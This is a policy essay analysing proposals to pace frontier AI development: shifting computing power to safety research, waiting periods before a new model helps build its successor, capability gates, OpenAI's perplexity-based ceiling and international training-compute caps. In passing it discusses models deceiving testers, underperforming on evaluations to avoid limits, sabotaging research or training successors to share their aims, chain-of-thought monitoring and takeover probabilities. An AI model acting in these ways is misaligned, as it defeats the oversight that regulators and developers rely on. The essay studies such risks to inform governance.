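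There are no regular accounts that could be used to calculate a better figure. Gan reports that Anthropic says in the registration statement for its share offering that it plans and assesses its computing power as a whole, not by individual workload. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research.

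### How much delay a given share buys

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the computing power for capability research grows by a factor *g* each year, and a company permanently moves a share *s* of it to safety. Capability research then has (1 − *s*) times what it would otherwise have had. It makes up the difference after a delay of *d* years, where (1 − *s*) × *gᵈ* = 1, so

*d* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*).

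The table gives the delay in months for three growth rates.

| Share of capability computing moved | *g* = 2 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| One third | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 27.9 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They rest on three assumptions: capability depends only on the computing power available for capability research, the company keeps buying chips at the same rate, and the safety work does nothing for capabilities. Better algorithms would shorten the delays. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. If that continued despite the shift, effective computing power would grow 12.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and moving 20% to safety research would delay capabilities by about one month.

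The share in the table is a share of capability research, not of everything the company runs. If a company uses half its computing power for capability research, moving 20% of its total computing power out of that research would cut the research's computing power by 40%, for a delay of 3.8 months at *g* = 5.

Moving a fixed share of computing power to safety research delays capability research only once, by a few months, after which it grows as fast as before. If total computing power grows fivefold a year, keeping the amount used for capability research flat requires moving 80% of the total by the end of the first year and 96% by the end of the second. Even halving the growth rate, so that two years bring the increase one year would have brought, requires moving 55% by the end of the first year and 80% by the end of the second.

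Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gets a shorter delay from a more detailed model. His imaginary company takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Its computing power doubles every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on computing grew in the year to mid-2026. Halving the computing power for capability research delays the expert-beating AI by 4.1 months, compared with 6.0 in the table. In Gan's model, progress depends on all the research done since the start, so the delay builds up gradually, and 18 months is too short for it to reach its full length. Over a much longer period, his equation gives the same six months as the table.

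Both calculations leave out competitors. If only one company moves effort from capabilities to safety research, its competitors' models may determine how fast the frontier advances.

### Telling safety research from capability research

Other safety work besides reinforcement learning from human feedback can also improve capabilities. Training a model to find mistakes in another model's code helps people supervise AI that writes more than they can read, but it also provides a reward signal for training models to code better. People can use tests of whether a model can do AI research to watch for recursive self-improvement, but developers can also use the scores as a target. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. A company that could do this reliably would also get more useful work out of the stronger model.

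A quota for safety research, like an exemption for it, gives companies a reason to define safety research too broadly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, predicts that a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work than the regulator does and most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

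One remedy is to exempt safety projects that officials or a panel of experts have approved in advance, and waiting periods for new models could include such an exemption. Advance approval suits large projects with written plans, but much research consists of small experiments that change from week to week. Researchers who need permission for each one will lose some of the time the rule was supposed to give them.

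Outside evaluators embedded in the company could judge the work as it happens by reading the code and checking whether a result from a "safety" project appears in the next commercial model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could also estimate how much a company stands to gain from capability insights in its safety work, and adjust the required share accordingly. Such estimates would be hard to make, and the company would have a strong incentive to dispute them.

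The AI Futures Project prefers a publication requirement. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code. Alternatively, they could donate that computing power to non-profits that work on AI safety. Auditors would only need to check that a company had published the work, not decide whether it counted as safety research. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% once the system seemed to work.

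Requiring publication is the most promising remedy because it changes what a company gains from mislabelling its research. A serious drawback is that companies may keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and we would then learn less from the research about the models people use. Foreign developers could also read anything published. The AI Futures Project proposes letting researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold specific details, but this brings back some of the case-by-case judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

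Gan's results suggest that careful classification is worthwhile. He considered 13 possibilities for how safety research works, and compared a rule fixed in advance with the rule a regulator would choose if she already knew which one was true. In one set of cases, the fixed rule left the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher. Knowing whether safety work also advanced capabilities would have removed this gap, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would have left it unchanged. This is because when safety work also speeds up capabilities, devoting a given share of effort to safety causes less delay, so the regulator can require a larger share. Gan assumed that this knowledge was free and perfect, but no auditor will have such knowledge.

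### When redirection is also a slowdown

Extra computing power for safety research slows development only if it comes from capability research rather than from customers. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, split as in Gan's baseline: 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. A year later it has 400 units and raises the safety share from 5% to 20%. If the increase comes entirely from the customers' share, safety gets 80 units instead of 20, but capability research still gets the 200 it would have had, so no model is delayed.

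If the difference comes out of capability research instead, that research gets 140 units and falls about three months behind. The 140 units are still nearly three times what it had the year before.

Moving staff to safety research, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, slows capability research for long only if nobody fills their old posts. As AI systems do more of the research, the division of computing power between capabilities and safety will matter more and the division of staff less.

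Moving effort to safety research can reduce risk without slowing capabilities, provided that the research works. In Gan's model, a company that takes the extra computing power for safety research from serving customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58% and still reaches every capability on its original date. Using more of that computing power early lowers the probability to 51%, because what researchers learn early makes every later stage safer. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to fit another judgement in the same example. The percentages therefore follow from those judgements and are not evidence that safety research would achieve this much.

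Taking computing power for safety research from capability research gives researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of the current level and delays better models for customers. Gan finds that this sacrifices less than taking the computing power from serving customers whenever capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so he concludes that the computing power should come from capability research. He acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. The answer also changes completely with assumptions about how much customers value extra service, which nobody has measured well.

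Sparing customers also makes political sense. IFP, a think tank that has proposed 23 preparatory measures on automated AI research, wants policies to interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI. Customers would notice a shortage immediately, but few would miss a model that a company had not yet built.

To ensure a slowdown, the AI Futures Project adds a second minimum. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. They would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since they could otherwise get capability work done through their customers. The project assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power spent on them directly. If capability research had been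 using half of the total, as in Gan's baseline, it would lose the equivalent of 80% of its computing power. In the table, that corresponds to a delay of 12 to 14 months with four- or fivefold growth.

Nearly all of that delay depends on the minimum for customers. Without it, a company could take the 25% for safety from what it uses to serve customers and continue capability research as before. A safety quota therefore slows progress only if the rule also limits capability research, and that limit has to tighten every year to lower the rate of progress rather than delay it once.

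## National rules that limit the pace of development

A law can also slow development without dividing up a company's chips. It can impose a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one, or set capability gates, which specify what a developer must prove before going further. Amodei proposed both on November 30, 2026, in his outline of federal legislation. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how capable AI may become relative to people. The table compares the three measures on the seven choices involved in any design.

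| Design choice | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's capability gates | OpenAI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Use of a new model to advance the next | Training and deployment | Capability relative to people |
| Trigger | A much more capable model | A capability threshold without matching safeguards | A capability threshold, based on perplexity and other tests |
| Duration | 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend | No fixed length | No fixed length |
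| Exemptions | Safety work | Models below the threshold | Models below the threshold |
| Whom it binds | Frontier companies | Frontier companies | Developers that agree to it |
| Who checks | Embedded evaluators and auditors | A regulator, with auditors and evaluators | Not stated |
| Exit | The period runs out | Safeguards reach the required standard | Developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards |

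Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement (the waiting period) and pacing (the gates). According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aviation and medicines, because one company that ignored a voluntary code could endanger the public. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

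### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement but accepts AI assisting in development. Under his proposal, a company that had just trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, explains that the wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model's properties. The restriction would then lapse unless a qualified agency extended it.

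Anthropic is testing a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capability research. It may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to run internally. Amodei admits that 14 days is far shorter than the period he proposes for the law, and he describes his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

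How much either version slows development depends on how often new models arrive. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, put the interval between models at three to four months since reasoning models arrived. If the cycle is 120 days and work on the next model can't begin until the current one is available to help, a wait of *w* days lengthens the cycle by *w*/120, which is 12% for 14 days and 75% for 90.

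Those are maximums, because researchers keep working with the older model during the wait. If they are a fraction *f* as productive with it as they would be with the new one, the cycle grows by only *w*(1 − *f*) days. The table compares the maximum with the result for *f* = 0.8.

| Waiting period | Longest possible increase in a 120-day cycle | Increase if the older model is 80% as productive |
|---|---|---|
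| 14 days | 12% | 2% |
| 60 days | 50% | 10% |
| 90 days | 75% | 15% |

The 80% is an illustration, and it would be too high if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one. A waiting period therefore slows progress only slightly while AI contributes little to its own development, and slows it more as that contribution grows. The wait is also more restrictive when development cycles are shorter. The Hyperdimensional essay says automated research might bring noticeably better models every one to two months. If each of those models depended on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, however fast the AI worked.

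The wording leaves several ways round the rule. "Much more capable" is not quantified, so a company could divide one large improvement into a series of small ones. It could also use a model before training ends, which is when Anthropic's 14 days start. Reinforcement learning can go on for a long time, and a partly trained model may already be good enough to write research code. A law would need to specify when the period starts and whether further training restarts it.

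Evaluators could check compliance from records of who used the model and for what, but they would still have to decide which uses "advance" the next model. For example, if an engineer has the new model repair the software that runs the company's chips, the cluster becomes more reliable for everyone, including the team preparing the next training run. The exemption for safety work raises the same difficulty as a safety quota.

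A more basic limitation is that the wait ends on a set date, whatever researchers have found by then. If they discover on day 80 that the model deceives its testers, the agency has ten days to understand the problem and extend the period. A regulator that is slow or short of staff will let the restriction lapse.

### Capability gates

A gate reverses that default. An agency sets a capability level and the safety and security standard that a model at that level must meet. If a company's model reaches the level without meeting the standard, the authorities can block its training or deployment until it does. Amodei suggests that a body such as CAISI, a US government organisation with which Anthropic already works on testing, should set the thresholds, but he doesn't propose specific ones.

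Amodei prefers gates to compute caps. His stated aim, as quoted by Common Dreams, is to slow progress "enough for safety to keep up", and a gate fits that aim more closely. A cap stops careful and careless developers at the same size of run, whereas a gate lets the careful ones continue. A gate also covers gains that don't come from larger training runs, and METR says Anthropic's recent acceleration is one of these. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing power. A company could keep improving its models that way without reaching a cap.

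A regulator can learn the size of a planned run from a company's proposal, but not what the finished model will be able to do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn this only after they have built the model. To block training rather than release, the regulator would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of partly trained versions. Some thresholds would fall between tests, and the company might pass them before anyone noticed.

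Amodei's first three principles would supply the information that a gate needs. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and before they released it. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Embedded evaluators would check the companies' accounts "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase of Amodei's quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

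This goes well beyond what Amodei asked for in June, when he modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would undergo outside tests, and the government could block its deployment if the risks were unacceptable. The threshold would determine which models needed testing but would not limit their size. By November his proposal would also let the government block training and internal use, which matters because a model that helps to build its successor can be dangerous before any customer sees it.

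In June he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A gate makes that protection more important, because an official could use the gate to halt one company while its competitors carried on.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a milder approach. The government would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories and countries, or creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Even then, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides. The Hyperdimensional essay is more sceptical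 still and opposes safety standards for frontier models for now, mainly out of doubt that policymakers could design them well. The essay predates the attack on Hugging Face by months, but the attack did not show how to write a better standard.

### Would reports and audits have any force?

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that the first three would bind anyone who didn't already want to comply. He likes the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, which often contain details that are embarrassing for the companies or alarming for everyone else. But he can't see how to write a requirement for such reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. His main example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

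He argues that a legal duty to test and audit models before release may change little unless a bad result has consequences, because the large laboratories already run such tests and outsiders already take part. He also thinks the promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators has not been fully realized in practice. Even companies with no misconduct to hide have trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and annoying for them.

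Amodei addresses the point about consequences with the power to block a model, which no voluntary audit has. But that power is only as strong as the standard behind it. An agency that bars "unacceptable" risk without defining it will have to win an argument with the company's experts every time, probably in court. If the law barred any model with a certain score on a certain test from running without certain safeguards, an auditor's report would settle most cases. Amodei leaves out such a rule, and Mowshowitz complains elsewhere that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests to other measures but has not named one.

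His criticism matters less for the waiting period. Evaluators with access to usage records can determine whether a company used its newest model for research last week without judging how dangerous the model is.

### OpenAI's ceiling and what perplexity measures

OpenAI gives an unusual reason for a ceiling, which is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman therefore propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people's own abilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold before going further.

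As the basis for the thresholds they suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model predicts a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a test text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th correct token the probability *pᵢ*. The average loss per token is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and perplexity is the exponential of that average, *e*^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing blindly among four options. A loss of 1.5 gives a perplexity of 4.5, and a loss of 1.4 gives 4.1. Lower is better.

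In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki disclosed how his company's models had scored. The figures are log-perplexities, which is another name for the loss *L*:

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
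| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks the breakthrough in mathematics could be followed by a similar burst of AI discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for research on monitoring to keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone they must reach before anyone exceeds that limit. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI has since said the criteria at the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model.

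Perplexity scores are comparable only when the models have predicted the same text. Computer code is more repetitive than most prose, so a model will usually get a lower score on code. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and a competitor that tested its models on novels would look worse even if they were just as good. The models must also divide the text into the same tokens. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 375. The first divides it into 250 tokens, for a loss of 1.5 per token and a perplexity of 4.5. The second divides it into 200 longer tokens, for a loss of 1.875 per token and a perplexity of 6.5.

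Both problems have partial solutions. Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's tokens, got permission to run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, and reported a loss of 0.819. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that other companies may need to divide the loss by the text's size in bytes instead. In the example above, both models would then score about 0.54 bits per byte. A regulator would still need a test text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

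A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the progress made in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Reasoning models and most of what made AI useful to programmers arrived between the two. If regulators in 2023 had set a perplexity ceiling slightly below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have developed nearly all of this without reaching it. A ceiling on perplexity alone would therefore have the same main weakness as a moratorium on pretraining.

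The scale is also uneven. No model can predict a text perfectly, because part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how large that part is. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach this floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. Equal improvements in the score would then add more danger the closer a model is to the floor. A developer near the ceiling could also easily worsen its score by training on less text of the kind in the test.

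OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to human intelligence, but perplexity only compares one model with another. No perplexity score shows that a model equals a person, and testing people wouldn't supply one because they are poor at guessing tokens. Somebody would have to decide separately which score is too far beyond human ability, and OpenAI says only that society must answer that question.

Still, developers can measure the loss during training, so an inspector could watch it fall and order a halt before the run finished. Most capability tests come too late for that. Perplexity also captures efficiency gains that a compute cap would miss, so Tenobrus thinks it is "directionally much better than just compute". Amodei prefers capability tests but welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure.

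OpenAI's published plan is not yet a rule. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They rely on standards shared between companies and give government no specific role. So far, the disclosure of OpenAI's scores is the only part of the plan that has required any sacrifice from the company.

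### Four options for the US government

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four detailed options for a domestic slowdown. It had worked them out in "the better part of a week" and expected to revise them. It suggests that the government start with the simplest option and move on to ones that would be more effective but are harder to carry out, choosing either the second or the third.

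The first option is a temporary pause on all improvements in frontier capabilities, including in models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The project sees the pause as a stopgap until officials have rules under which training can resume, and says it may be better to skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away.

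The second is the pair of minimums from the previous section, one for customers and one for published safety research. Officials would measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums based on the results. A company might make its models underperform on the tests to avoid stricter limits. The project thinks auditors could usually detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

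The main reservation about fixed minimums is that most of the delay comes while models are still fairly weak. A month of delay is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. Verification is also a problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the project, works through an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. The company would log each job's chip-hours and purpose. Dean and Larsen concluded that this basic method was not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, the error is tolerable when capability research is allowed 20%. But the August minimums leave only 5% for capability research, and an error of that size would more than double it.

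Under the third option, companies could not use a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This wait would be three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's and would apply to every model, however small the improvement. With a new model every 120 days, the best one researchers could use would always be at least two generations old. Customers would get each model well before the company's own researchers could use it, so the public would see new abilities before those abilities had sped up development. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims.

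People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have little reason to oppose this option, because they would expect it to change very little. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The project thinks they could learn to do this with practice. It would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

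The fourth option regulates risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period will lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and forbid the company to let it exceed a limit. The company could then lower its risk in the least expensive way, perhaps by withdrawing a model that misbehaved or using a design that is less efficient but easier for people to monitor.

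As an example, the project assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that this rule could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project puts the average limit for each at roughly 1% a month, which it calls "enormously high". The FAA's standard for aircraft is far stricter, allowing at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

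A monthly limit also lets total risk grow as a transition gets longer. If the companies' risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk per month reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30 months. To keep the combined risk at 40% over 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% per month. A government that slowed development without tightening the monthly limit could face more total risk than it planned for.

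The project likes this option best in principle but trusts it least if it is carried out badly. It depends on assessors who can accurately quantify the risk of events that have never happened, while companies press them for lower estimates. It rewards low risk in the near term and may neglect research whose benefits come only later. An official could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company the government disliked, which is harder with a compute minimum that applies equally to everyone.

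The team is confident that strict limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, for which its members' median forecasts fall between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting strict limits today would be clearly good and others think it would be roughly neutral, but all want a moderate trial now so that officials and auditors can learn how to run one. They suggest that the trial require a minimum of 5–20% of computing power to go to safety.

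Any domestic rule uses up some of the American lead. Amodei says that lead is sometimes 6 to 12 months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at about 4 to 8. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep moving at the speed American companies had before the rule, a 90-day waiting period would use it up in 14 months at its maximum effect, or in nearly four years if it made the cycle only 15% longer. Chinese developers would probably slow down as well, since they copy American methods and train on the output of American models. The project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped completely. It concludes that the United States can gain at most a year or so by itself, and that a longer delay would require China to slow down too.

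## International limits on the size of training runs

A treaty between the United States and China needs a limit that each government can check on the other's territory, so most drafts cap the number of FLOP in a training run. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete model treaty with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to hold back superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign.

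### What the draft treaty would restrict

The treaty sorts training runs by size, and AI chips by how many work together. It counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of older models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
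| Runs between 10²² FLOP and the bans | – | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Runs below 10²² FLOP | – | Unrestricted |
| Clusters of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored sites |

To get approval, the developer must hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each agree in writing before training starts. An international technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, medical AI and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

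A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is small by current standards. About 300 chips could finish it in three months, while a 10²⁶ run would need 100 times as many to finish in the same time. Outside estimates are that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, which are 20 and 500 times the 10²⁴ limit.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The treaty leaves these in use because many have published weights that no government could recall, but it restricts training them further, which closes the main gap in a moratorium on pretraining. A company could still find better ways to prompt an old model, and the technical body would have to test for such gains.

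One assumption behind the treaty may be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up AI research much just by running. They warn that once such models exist, governments must control inference as well as training, which means monitoring what people use AI for. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that this point may have arrived. A government that signed the treaty today would probably need more intrusive checks than Scher and colleagues hoped for.

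### Why the limit counts operations

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, which is also a problem for capability gates. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. An inspector can, however, check a declared FLOP count against the number of chips and how long they run.

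The drawback is that nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, so drafters choose very different thresholds, depending partly on how much risk they will accept. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them, four of which set thresholds. The four are the model treaty, the "Compute Pause Button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

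| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on a cluster's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Compute Pause Button | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP a second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

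The strictest ban has a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. If leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as David Sacks says, the two highest caps would hold training at about its present scale, while the model treaty would return it to a scale that companies passed years ago. The figure for the Compute Pause Button is less certain than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the threshold for a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example from regulatory proposals in which exceeding the threshold triggers closer scrutiny.

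A limit on computing speed gives other countries time to notice a violation. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both ban training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, but their speed limits differ. A cluster would need more than three years to reach that size at *A Narrow Path*'s limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, and less than four months at *Keep the Future Human*'s limit of 10²⁰. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the model treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would reach its lower limit on post-training much sooner.

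### How a fixed cap loses its force

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years can do what a run of *C* × *gᵗ* could do at the start. A fixed cap therefore loosens by a factor of *k* in

*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate of threefold progress a year. The table also shows sixfold progress to illustrate what might happen if AI sped up the research.

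| With the algorithms of the day the cap began, a 10²⁴ run would match a run of | Threefold progress | Sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4's size) | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4's size) | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |

These rows compare the sizes of runs, not the quality of the models they produce. If algorithms have kept to the trend of becoming three times more efficient each year, they are now about sixty times more efficient than when GPT-4 came out, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 should already produce a better model than GPT-4.

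The trend is only an average, and some progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that how much several major improvements help depends on the size of the run. If they help large runs most, a low cap would weaken more slowly than the table suggests.

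Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects better algorithms and data to keep improving AI even under a cap below the size of today's runs. That is right in the long run, but under a low cap, new models would at first be worse than the best existing ones. If the best existing models took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and new models were limited to 10²⁴, new models would take more than six years to catch up if training efficiency tripled each year, or just under four years if it grew sixfold each year. Until then, the frontier would advance only through limited post-training and better use of existing models.

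A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would slow AI development from the first day. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. Under the cap, only the threefold growth from algorithms would remain, which is a little over two-fifths of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. Two measures called "compute caps" can therefore belong to different categories, one a temporary stop and the other pacing.

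Negotiators could lower the cap to compensate. If training became three times as efficient each year, they would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to keep it equally strict. After just over four years it would reach 10²², where the treaty's monitoring begins. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the cap using broad tests of ability. The panel could lower it whenever a model matched an earlier one with fewer FLOP. They also suggest leaving a large safety margin, because such tests are still imprecise.

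Each cut would also make smaller clusters worth monitoring. The 16-chip limit would shrink to about five chips after a year and to a single chip after two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict research to avoid the need for it.

### Restrictions on research

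The treaty would restrict research into four things:

- better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose models;
- methods of training outside monitored sites;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

AI research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international office would divide restricted research into work that may continue under supervision and work that nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish.

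Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include restrictions anyway because a cap on computation doesn't limit research, the other main source of progress. They also worry that a cap might have no effect on approaches to AI that need far less computing power than today's.

The restriction could work even if some people ignored it. Scher speculatively guesses that illegality and stigma would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% of the effort it would take about 21 years, instead of 2.1, to make a cap effectively ten times looser. The real delay might be much shorter, because some of the lost effort would have duplicated other work, the researchers who carried on might be among the best, and AI systems could replace some of those who stopped.

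American nuclear law is a precedent for controlling ideas as well as equipment. Since 1946, it has made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The Court's best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

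Nuclear weapons designers know that they are designing weapons, but an AI researcher could need an official ruling to find out whether her next experiment was legal, because safety research can also improve capabilities. If work is misclassified under a safety quota, the company loses some credit towards its target, but under these limits someone could go to prison.

### What each layer of verification can establish

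Verification requires more than one check because it has to show that monitored sites follow the rules, that new chips go to those sites, and that no large cluster exists elsewhere.

| Layer | What it can establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
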